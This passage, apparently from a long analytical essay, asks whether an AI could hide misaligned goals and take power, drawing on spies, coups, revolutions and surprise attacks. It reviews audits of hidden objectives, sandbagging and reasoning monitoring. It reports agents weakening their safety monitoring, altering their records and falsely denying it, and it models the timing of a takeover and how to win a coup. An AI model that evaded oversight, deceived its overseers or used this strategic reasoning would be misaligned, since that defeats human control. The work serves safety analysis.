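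The paper's editor replied in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that the conclusions should survive the original error, though someone ought to check. The science writer Martin Robbins answered that if a major error doesn't change a paper's conclusion, there is reason to doubt the method. The most common objection is that Grimes used only conspiracies that had been exposed. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares him to someone who judges toupees only by the ones he notices, which will be the bad ones. Grimes acknowledges that using exposed conspiracies might make *p* too high. But he also overestimated the size of the groups, for example by counting the whole staff of the National Security Agency, which makes *p* too low. Nobody knows which error is larger.

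His own cases also undermine the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the bad forensics before anything happened. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals for decades. In both cases, plenty of people could have known, but it took a long time for someone with influence to care. Markopolos had the same trouble getting attention for Madoff's fraud.

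I would not put much weight on any particular number from a model whose key parameter varies sixtyfold across three cases.

The general pattern is more believable: for a given *p*, if ten times as many people know, a leak is roughly ten times as likely, as long as the risk is small.

### Large secrets that held

Some very large groups have kept secrets for years. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Germany and Japan never discovered what it was doing. For that many people over three years, Grimes's formula gives a 70% chance of exposure even at the lowest *p*. But most of the workers did not know what they were making, and the formula should count only people who know enough to give the secret away.

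The Soviet Union did find out about the Manhattan Project. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, separately passed it information about the bomb's design. Stalin knew about the project before Harry Truman, who learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. The secrecy also raised suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Hall's spying stayed secret much longer than the project did, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

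The Soviet biological weapons program was a larger and longer deception. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments got a detailed inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

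These cases show that a program can stay secret despite a large staff and a fatal accident. But governments ran both programs, and they could censor the press, imprison people who talked and, in the Soviet case, stop them from leaving the country. An AI that was still hiding from the authorities would have none of these powers.

### The secrets nobody found

Nearly all of this evidence comes from secrets that came out, which distorts it in several ways. Most obviously, detection looks more likely than it is. A database of known spies includes only those who were discovered, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of all spies are discovered. Herbig thinks there are undoubtedly more whom nobody has uncovered.

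Known cases also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. In 1996 the FBI arrested Robert Lipka, a former National Security Agency employee, 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence. If he had died in 1995, he might never have appeared in the data. Long spying careers appear to have become less common, falling from 37% of spies who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began after 1989, a decline Herbig calls heartening. Some of it may only reflect spies who had not yet been caught, since a spy who began in 2005 and escaped notice until 2020 could not appear in a study that ended in 2015. The drop in the 1980s came entirely from a larger number of failed attempts. Among people who managed to pass something on, the share who lasted at least five years was 40% for those who began before 1980 and 42% for those who began in the 1980s.

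Undetected cases probably include a disproportionate number of the most skilled deceivers. This matters because the standard for a human-level AI is the best individuals, and the median embezzler is a poor guide to them. Famous cases, by contrast, overrepresent long deceptions, since people remember Hanssen and Montes partly because they lasted so long. Of the evidence here, only the Arthur Andersen study estimates undetected cases directly, and it covers companies, not lone individuals trying to avoid notice.

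A single careful insider with human-level skill can often stay hidden for several years, and occasionally for two decades. The insiders who lasted longest mostly did their ordinary jobs and passed on information, which takes little visible activity. Ames's position became more dangerous once the Soviets acted on what he told them, and Madoff needed ever more money to keep his fraud going. An AI that only had to behave well and wait would be more like Montes. It would lose that advantage once it began gathering power, and each person it let in on the plan might talk.

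## Would an AI hide its goals better or worse than a human mole?

When an investigator interviewed Ana Montes in 1996, he had only one chance, and the interview warned her that somebody was suspicious. If he could have copied her, offered each copy a different opportunity to betray her country and then erased its memory, she would probably not have stayed hidden for another five years. An AI's makers can do roughly this. They can also record everything the AI does, read much of what it writes to itself while working, search the data it learned from, and examine its internal activity.

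Repeating the same test can expose an AI's hidden goals. If an AI gives itself away at random in 1% of trials, one trial will almost certainly miss it, but 300 trials have a 95% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If the AI responds the same way every time, repeating the test reveals nothing new, and the testers need to try different situations.

An AI has some advantages over a human mole. It has no spouse to confide in and no unexplained spending to raise suspicion. It also doesn't get nervous, though this may help less than expected, since Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. More importantly, it may recognize tests. A mole who finds a safe open will often assume the opportunity is real, whereas an AI has good reason to suspect that its makers are watching.

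Recognizing most tests would not be enough, though. If testers stage 1,000 fake opportunities for every real one and the AI recognizes 99% of the fakes, ten fakes still look real to it. When an opportunity looks real, the odds are then ten to one that it's a test, so a cautious AI would have to let nearly all of these opportunities pass. This only works if the tests are varied, because an AI that spots a flaw they all share can recognize every one of them.

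### Audits of planted secrets

Anthropic hid a goal in a version of its Claude model to test whether people could find it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). AI companies often train a model using a reward model, a second AI that scores its answers. The researchers trained Claude on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the mistakes they had left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

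Four teams who hadn't been told the goal then had three days to find it. The three that succeeded had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and its training data. They combined interviews with the model, searches of the data, and a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into parts people can interpret. The fourth team failed, but it could only send the model questions, as a customer would.

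People hunting a human mole are always in the fourth team's position, so the exercise is good evidence that an AI's makers have an advantage over them. It is weaker evidence that the makers would find a goal nobody had planted, because the teams knew there was a hidden goal to find and the training data contained documents that pointed to it. A goal that arose by accident might not leave such obvious clues.

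In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less encouraging result from an exercise on sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. One team trained five models, some of which secretly underperformed, and another tried ten methods of identifying those models but couldn't do so reliably. Extra training on the task restored the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers may therefore be able to undo some kinds of concealment without ever detecting them, which nobody can do with a human mole. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, reports that models at the time could sandbag if researchers told them to, but that AISI had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously.

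In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether models were capable of scheming at all. They used five tests of whether a model could reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven of whether it could reason usefully about itself and its surroundings. None of the leading models of the time reached a concerning level on either set. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't do severe harm by scheming once people are using it. This argument is strong for models that fail because it doesn't require knowing what the model wants, but it doesn't apply to models that pass.

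### Reading an AI's written reasoning

Most leading AI systems write out some of their reasoning before they act, a little like a mole keeping a diary that the employer could read. *CoT Monitoring*, an early OpenAI paper, tested how useful this text is for catching models that cheat on programming tasks. A monitoring AI that read the reasoning could catch cheating far more effectively than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs, even if the monitor was weaker than the model.

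A model's written reasoning is only useful if it reflects what the model is doing, and training can make it less accurate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably responsible.

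The model learned not to mention shortcuts, much as office workers learn not to put certain things in emails. This did not require a plan to deceive. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

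Avoiding this mistake seems hard. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal, and that this was at least the second such accident at Anthropic. Companies can also overlook an ability because nobody has a test for it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what its reasoning shows, and that the benchmark that revealed this didn't exist when the model came out.

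In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. By December, AISI had evidence that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. When researchers told recent models to control what their reasoning showed, they did so better than earlier models but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

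AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

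These tests measured what models can do when instructed, so they are not evidence that the models have anything to hide. They do suggest which parts of a takeover would be easiest to conceal. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful when bad behavior is difficult to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning. Keeping quiet about a goal takes very little reasoning, but planning to seize power from people who plan as well as the AI does would presumably take far more than 40 minutes of thought. As long as AI systems do their longest thinking in writing, monitors could read much of that plan.

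The newest models are also suspicious. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it. This doesn't show that it can tell tests from ordinary use. If it were just as suspicious in ordinary use, it would have to behave well there too to keep its goals hidden. More worryingly, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them that a monitor was watching.

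Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Either trend would reduce the number of bad acts people see, so a drop in that number is hard to interpret.

### Agents caught misbehaving in 2026

Evidence from outside these tests comes mostly from OpenAI. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (*Fortune*, 2026). In one of the most serious, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026) reported that the Australian government didn't hear about the breach until September. OpenAI may have noticed it much sooner.

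Two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 look more like the work of a mole. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its work, but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). If the agents were trying to hide something, they did it badly. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their activity records as well as weaken monitoring, but that their reasoning remained readable in these cases. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with it.

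AISI has had similar trouble. It once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. According to AISI, the model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a separate incident in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened its controls, which now include monitoring tests as they run.

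If agents had a lasting hidden goal, those doing unrelated jobs would probably take steps toward the same end, such as acquiring access that none of the jobs required, and would continue after the jobs were finished. The published accounts of these incidents don't show this. Most of the agents seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks by means that nobody had approved.

Models can still deceive in ways that respond to the chance of getting caught. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating on tasks was influenced by its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. This is more like an employee padding his expenses when he thinks nobody will check than like a mole.

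The list of incidents, like a database of known spies, also includes only cases that somebody noticed. Its nineteen clumsy agents therefore provide almost no evidence about careful ones.

### Waiting for better odds

Carlsmith expects few warning shots, partly because a system must understand how power would help it before it can deliberately seek power. A system that understands this can probably also foresee the consequences of getting caught, so it has a reason to wait, and people may get little practice at dealing with failed attempts.

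How long it would wait depends on what it has to lose. Suppose that, compared with carrying on quietly, an AI would gain *G* from a successful attempt and lose *L* from a failed one. With a probability of success *p*, an attempt is worthwhile only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If an AI would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it needs better than even odds to justify an attempt. If it would lose only a quarter as much, any chance above 20% is enough. An AI whose makers were about to replace it might have very little to lose, so it might make an attempt that would probably fail. Companies replace their models often, so this could produce more warning shots than Carlsmith's argument suggests.

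An AI with only human-level judgment would also sometimes act too early and get caught. Even if it wanted to wait for good odds, it would have to estimate them, and capable people often get such estimates wrong. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, evidently thought he could pay cash for a house without exposing himself. If many AI systems were waiting, the first to act would tend to be those that had overestimated their chances, and people would catch most of them. These failures would be useful warnings, but they wouldn't reveal how many systems with better judgment were still waiting.

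### Do many copies make a conspiracy?

A company may run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model at once. If each copy is like a separate conspirator, keeping a secret should be very hard. In Grimes's model, a conspiracy of 200,000 people has more than a 40% chance of being exposed within a year, even at the lowest leak rate. Copies differ in some ways that could cause leaks, since they work on different things for different people and their answers vary at random. A persistent user might also talk one into confessing.

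Human conspiracies often break up because their members differ. One has a guilty conscience, and another quarrels with the leader or wants the reward for informing. Copies of one model start with the same goals, and nobody has to recruit them. They might hardly need to communicate, because each could predict what the others would do from what it would do itself. In these respects they are more like a single mole working in many places than a group of conspirators.

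Copies of one model are also easier to expose than separate human moles. The FBI's arrest of Ames in 1994 did not expose Robert Hanssen, who remained free for another seven years. But if testers get one copy of a model to reveal a hidden goal, they learn something about every copy, and they can retrain or withdraw all of them.

The copies also have far more opportunities to make a mistake. In an invented example, 200,000 copies each do 50 tasks a day, and each gives itself away once in a million tasks. An equally careful human mole doing 50 tasks a day would slip about once in 55 years. Together, the copies would slip ten times a day, and monitors that caught only 1% of the slips would still catch one about every ten days. As with repeated tests, this assumes that slips happen at random. If the model wouldn't slip in any of the situations it meets, running more copies of it won't produce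 slips.

Whether copies share a secret matters most when one AI monitors another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. If the monitor is a copy of the agent it is watching, it may have the same hidden goal and choose not to report what it sees. The FBI once made this mistake when it asked Hanssen, one of the people who had betrayed two of its Soviet sources, to help find out who had betrayed them. A weaker model from a different company would be a less capable investigator, but it would be less likely to share the hidden goal.

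## How often do coups, revolutions and surprise attacks succeed?

An AI that had hidden its goals would at some point have to take power from people who wanted to keep it. People have tried to seize power from one another often enough for researchers to count the attempts and the successes. Coups are the most useful comparison, because the plotters already work inside the state they want to seize and rely on its leaders not suspecting them. Revolutions and surprise attacks give some idea of how well attempts from outside the state succeed.

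### Coups

The most widely used count of coups comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). The paper defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. By October 2024 the updated list had 491 attempts and 245 successes, according to *coups and regimes*, an analysis that uses it.

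| Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2002 | 439 | 215 | 49% |
| 2003–2010 | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| 2011–October 2024 | 34 | 18 | 53% |
| All | 491 | 245 | 50% |

The 2011–2024 row is the difference between the two versions of the list, so some of it may come from changes to older entries. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger in August 2026, and they expect to revise the list substantially soon.

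Coups have become much rarer, but their success rate has stayed fairly close to half. Plotters carried out 12 successful coups each in 1963 and 1966. Using the same data, The Hindu counted only 22 attempts, successful or not, in the whole of the 2010s. Attempts then became more frequent, mostly in Africa, where Index on Censorship reports 13 from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful.

Other researchers get somewhat different rates. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. So 54% of the coups launched succeeded, or 41% if conspiracies count as failures. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares several lists for 1950 to 2017. The success rate is 48% in the paper's own list and 40% in one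 compiled by Monty and Donna Marshall.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. Pew Research Center, using a different list, reported in 2017 that the success rate had fallen from well over half of attempts before 1970 to a quarter in the 2010s. The NewsHawks' *There have been about 475 global coup attempts since 1950*, which reprints an Oxford encyclopedia article, uses Powell and Thyne's data and describes a much higher success rate in recent years than before. Successful coups are hard to miss, so researchers probably disagree mostly about which failures to count. About half of attempts seem to succeed, give or take ten percentage points, but it is unclear whether the rate is rising or falling.

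Seven days is also a low threshold. In January 2022 an officer in Burkina Faso overthrew the civilian government, and eight months later other officers overthrew him (Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022)). Both coups count as successes. The threshold does exclude the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, because they held power for only three days.

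### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that neither superior troop numbers nor greater public support explains why coups succeed. He spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana, and he analyzed attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he says there is no evidence that popular opinion affects coups. Most of the officers he interviewed told him that they wanted to be on the winning side and that their own politics had little to do with their choice, as the historian Danny Orbach reports in a review of the book.

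Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation where each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. For example, suppose each of ten battalion commanders will join a coup if he expects at least five of the others to join. If they all expect it to succeed, they all join and it succeeds, but if they all expect it to fail, nobody joins and it fails, even though the troops, the weapons and the commanders' opinions are the same in both cases.

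The plotters' main job is then to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact", so they try to seize the radio and television stations. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports Singh's view that they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that everyone important supports them, rather than to justify themselves. Even if the announcement is false when they make it, it may become true within a few hours.

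The Soviet coup of 1991 failed in the same way. The plotters commanded far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the word that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters began to doubt that soldiers would obey them, so they called off their attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed soon after.

If Singh is right, coups led by senior officers should succeed most often, because senior officers can most easily convince other officers that the outcome is already decided. By his count, almost 70% of coups led from the top of the military succeeded, compared with about 40% of those led by majors and colonels and about 30% of those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Majors and colonels command the fighting units, so a theory based on firepower would not predict that generals do so much better. But subordinates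 are also used to obeying generals, and some may follow orders without thinking much about who will win.

Albrecht and colleagues found an even larger gap when they sorted plotters by political position instead of rank. Officers who belonged to the political elite, such as defense ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76% of their attempts, compared with 29% for all other officers. An officer's political position can change while his rank stays the same. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt was a colonel both when he led a coup from outside the elite in 1952 and when he led another from inside the junta in 1954.

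Orbach finds Singh's theory useful but thinks it leaves out too much. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, so the plotters' claims of universal support were no longer believable once people knew he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand rebel soldiers seized much of the city center, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Beliefs about who would win mattered in both cases, but ideology limited what people could believe.

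The failed Turkish coup of 2016 counts against the advice about broadcasting. The plotters took over a major television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Officers now have so many ways to get news that controlling what a whole officer corps believes is much harder.

### Revolutions

People with no position inside the state usually need a mass movement or an armed one. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted a campaign as successful if its stated goal was fully met within a year of its peak and the campaign had clearly contributed. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of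 the violent ones.

Both rates have fallen since. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. This may be partly because the movements were smaller. The average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved about 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Chenoweth also thinks that governments have become better at dividing and discrediting movements, and that movements have relied too much on street protests that they can organize quickly online.

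Critics have mostly attacked the way the dataset separates violent from nonviolent campaigns. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots, arson or fights with the police. In Egypt in 2011, for example, crowds burned down dozens of police stations. If such campaigns belong in a separate category, the success of peaceful ones is harder to judge. The dataset also leaves out movements that a government crushed before they had a thousand participants, which inflates both success rates. People may also choose peaceful methods more often where the government is already weak, in which case the methods explain less of the success.

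For an AI, the 26% and 8% figures are probably more relevant than the 53%. A nonviolent campaign works by getting very large numbers of people to stop cooperating with a government they want to remove. An AI could hardly do that unless millions of people wanted what it wanted, or thought they did.

### Surprise attacks

Attackers often achieve surprise, even though governments spend heavily on avoiding it. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts examined the major sudden attacks since the start of the Second World War and found that the victims had nearly always received warnings. Their leaders discounted the warnings, waited for better information, or worried that mobilizing would provoke a war. False alarms made this worse. Israel went on alert for an Egyptian attack in the spring of 1973, and when none came, its leaders were slower to believe signs of an attack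 in October.

Surprise also helps a great deal in battle. Barton Whaley, a specialist in military deception, compared battles from 1914 onwards in *Stratagem* (1969). About 60% of the attacks that began without surprise ended in serious defeat for the attacker. Hardly any of the attacks with the most complete surprise ended that way, and about a third of them went far better than the attacker had hoped. Better commanders may explain some of this difference, since they are more likely to achieve surprise and more likely to win without it.

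Winning a battle is not the same as winning a war, however. Here are ten well-known sudden attacks from the period Betts covered:

| Attack | Early result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Germany on Norway, 1940 | Seized the main ports within a day | Held Norway until Germany's defeat in 1945 |
| Germany on France and the Low Countries, 1940 | France sought an armistice within six weeks | Lost France in 1944 |
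| Germany on the Soviet Union, 1941 | Took about three million prisoners by the end of the year | Total defeat |
| Japan on the United States, 1941 | Crippled the Pacific Fleet's battleships | Total defeat |
| North Korea on South Korea, 1950 | Took Seoul in three days | Stalemate near the original border |
| China on UN forces in Korea, 1950 | Drove them out of the North | Same stalemate |
| Israel on Egypt, 1956 | Took most of Sinai within days | Withdrew under American pressure |
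| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | Destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in hours | Won in six days |
| Soviet Union on Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Occupied the country in about a day | Kept control until 1989 |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Crossed the Suez Canal and overran part of the Golan Heights | Israel reversed most of their gains |

All ten attackers did well at first. Only the attacks of 1967 and 1968 clearly gave the attacker a lasting victory, though China saved North Korea. Ten famous cases are not a random sample, so the exact proportion means little, but far more attackers did well at first than won in the end.

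Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor damaged or sank all eight battleships there, and Japan lost only 29 aircraft. But the American aircraft carriers were at sea, and the repair yards and fuel stores survived. Japan's leaders hoped to seize Southeast Asia and then fight from a position strong enough to make the United States accept a negotiated peace. Instead, the attack made Americans willing to fight a long war against Japan, which had a much smaller economy. Six months later, Japan lost four carriers at the Battle of Midway.

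The German invasion of the Soviet Union surprised Stalin even though he had received more than 80 warnings, by Whaley's later count. The German planners knew how to win the first battles but badly misjudged what the Soviet Union would do after losing them. They assumed that the Soviet state would collapse within months. In August 1941 the chief of the German army staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that they had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

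Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 had mixed results. By the ceasefire, Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army and were about 100 kilometers from Cairo. Syria got back almost none of the land it had lost in 1967. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had mainly wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock, and Egypt recovered all of Sinai by 1982 through a peace treaty. A surprise attack could achieve Sadat's limited aim, unlike the conquest of the Soviet Union. An AI trying to disempower humanity would have a larger aim than either, and it would need to keep its opponents defeated.

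### When to spend a surprise

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, models when to use a hidden advantage that loses much of its value once an enemy has seen it in use, such as an enemy code that has been broken or a network of double agents. On each occasion, the owner sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the advantage or save it. Saving it risks the enemy discovering it in the meantime.

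The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified version. Suppose that the stakes on each occasion are a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Using the advantage wins the current stakes but uses it up. If the owner saves it, it survives until the next occasion with probability *q*. Let *V* be the value of having the advantage before the stakes are known. Waiting is then worth *qV*, so the owner should act only if the stakes are higher than the threshold *t* = *qV*. Because the owner gets either the stakes or *t*, whichever is larger,

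*V* = (1 + *t*²)/2

Multiplying both sides by *q* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*²))/*q*

| Chance that an unused advantage survives (*q*) | Stakes needed to use it (*t*) | Share of occasions that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 73% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.87 | 13% |

The less likely a secret is to be discovered, the longer its owner should wait for an important occasion to use it. During the Second World War, for example, Britain controlled practically all of Germany's spies in the country as double agents, and for years it let them send a good deal of accurate information to build their credibility. In 1944 it used them to convince Germany that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main invasion would come near Calais.

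Axelrod concluded that people should not use an opponent's behavior when the stakes are low to predict its behavior when they are very high. If an AI's hidden advantage is its record of honesty, years of good behavior on small tasks would be weak evidence about what it would do if it could seize something important. The stakes would also tend to rise as people gave the AI more responsibility, which would give it another reason to wait. Axelrod's model does not include this trend.

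The AI's makers can influence *q*. If they often replace their models and search them thoroughly for hidden goals, a secret is less likely to survive, and an AI that reasoned this way would act when less was at stake. That would mean more attempts, but each would come when it could do less damage. This reasoning doesn't take superhuman strategic ability, since British intelligence officers managed it.

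### How well the comparison fits an AI

People launch a coup when they think they can win, so the 50% success rate for coups is not the chance that a randomly chosen group of plotters would have. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models plotters who act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. In this model, the success rate depends on how plotters weigh risk against reward and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. That would explain why the rate has stayed near half while the number of attempts fell sharply.

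It also means that the rate can't be applied directly to an AI. The minimum chance of success that justifies an attempt depends on how much the plotters could gain or lose. If they judged their chances correctly and always acted at exactly that minimum, their success rate would equal it, so a rate of one-half suggests that they have about as much to lose as to gain. An AI with little to lose might act with a 20% chance of success and fail four times out of five, while a patient AI with a lot to lose might wait until it was almost sure to win. Neither success rate would measure how likely the AI was to get such an opportunity.

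Coup datasets also undercount plots that ended before any open attempt. Powell and Thyne leave them out because they are hard to verify and governments invent plots to justify arrests. They rejected 167 events from earlier lists because nobody had openly tried to seize power. The Cline Center includes conspiracies, but only those that somebody heard about. Orbach describes a group of Japanese officers who twice planned a coup in the early 1930s and gave up when senior generals turned against them. Other plotters must have given up without leaving any record. If only half of all serious plots led to an attempt, a plot would have about a one-in-four chance of success. Being caught during preparation would count as failure for an AI, so the success rate per plot is more relevant than the rate per attempt.

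Coup leaders also usually have armed followers, which an AI would not automatically have. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) finds that soldiers led most of the 474 coups it covers and civilians led only a small number. A position in government is not enough without armed followers. Mamadou Dia was prime minister of Senegal when he attempted a coup in 1962, and it failed because he couldn't win support throughout the military. Officers who join a coup can also expect its leader to reward them, and they know of many men like him who have run countries. They would have less reason to expect either of an AI, so it would be harder for an AI to look like the inevitable winner.

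Most coups happen in states that are easier to seize than the United States and China, which an AI would have to overcome. Both countries have large armies, nuclear weapons and no recent history of successful coups. Africa and the Americas account for 69% of the attempts in Powell and Thyne's original data. Europe had only 12 attempts, a third of which succeeded. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) cites Singh's finding that 80% of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000.

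Finally, a coup takes only one state, and nobody has ever taken over the whole world, not even the small forces that conquered much larger empires. Suppose that an AI needed to seize five major powers and had the 76% success rate of elite officers in each. If the five attempts were independent, it would succeed in all of them about 25% of the time, or 3% if its success rate in each were 50%. Independence is unlikely, since the first coup would alert the other governments. The AI could avoid this by striking everywhere at once, but it would then have to keep its preparations secret in all five countries. But if all five powers relied on copies of the same AI, success in one might make success in the rest much more likely.

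Even with these limits, the record shows that taking over a single state doesn't require superhuman skill. Ordinary officers and politicians have done it about 245 times since 1950. Those who started inside the political elite succeeded about three times in four, and there is no sign that they were strategic geniuses. This step in the takeover argument is therefore still fairly plausible without superhuman strategy, if the AI already holds an insider's position.

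How much an AI would gain from being an insider depends on its role. An AI that only advised a defense ministry would have access but no authority, and might end up in Dia's position. One that passed on orders, controlled weapons or ran the systems through which officers learn what other officers are doing would be much better placed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns that AI is spreading and strengthening false information during coups, when perceptions can decide the outcome. If Singh's account is correct, an AI that controlled a military's communications could make a coup appear to have succeeded before most officers knew about it.

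## Could it gain a decisive lead and hold it against people who coordinate?

Seizing one government would leave an AI facing all the others. To disempower humanity, it would need a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". He thinks whoever held that advantage could set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. An AI could kill a great many people without such an advantage, for instance in an attack that also destroyed the AI, but it couldn't rule anyone afterward.

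Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses a test that is easier to apply. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it keeps advancing, and would plausibly be willing to do so. It doesn't have to occupy anyone's territory, because rivals whose technology has stopped advancing will fall further behind every year.

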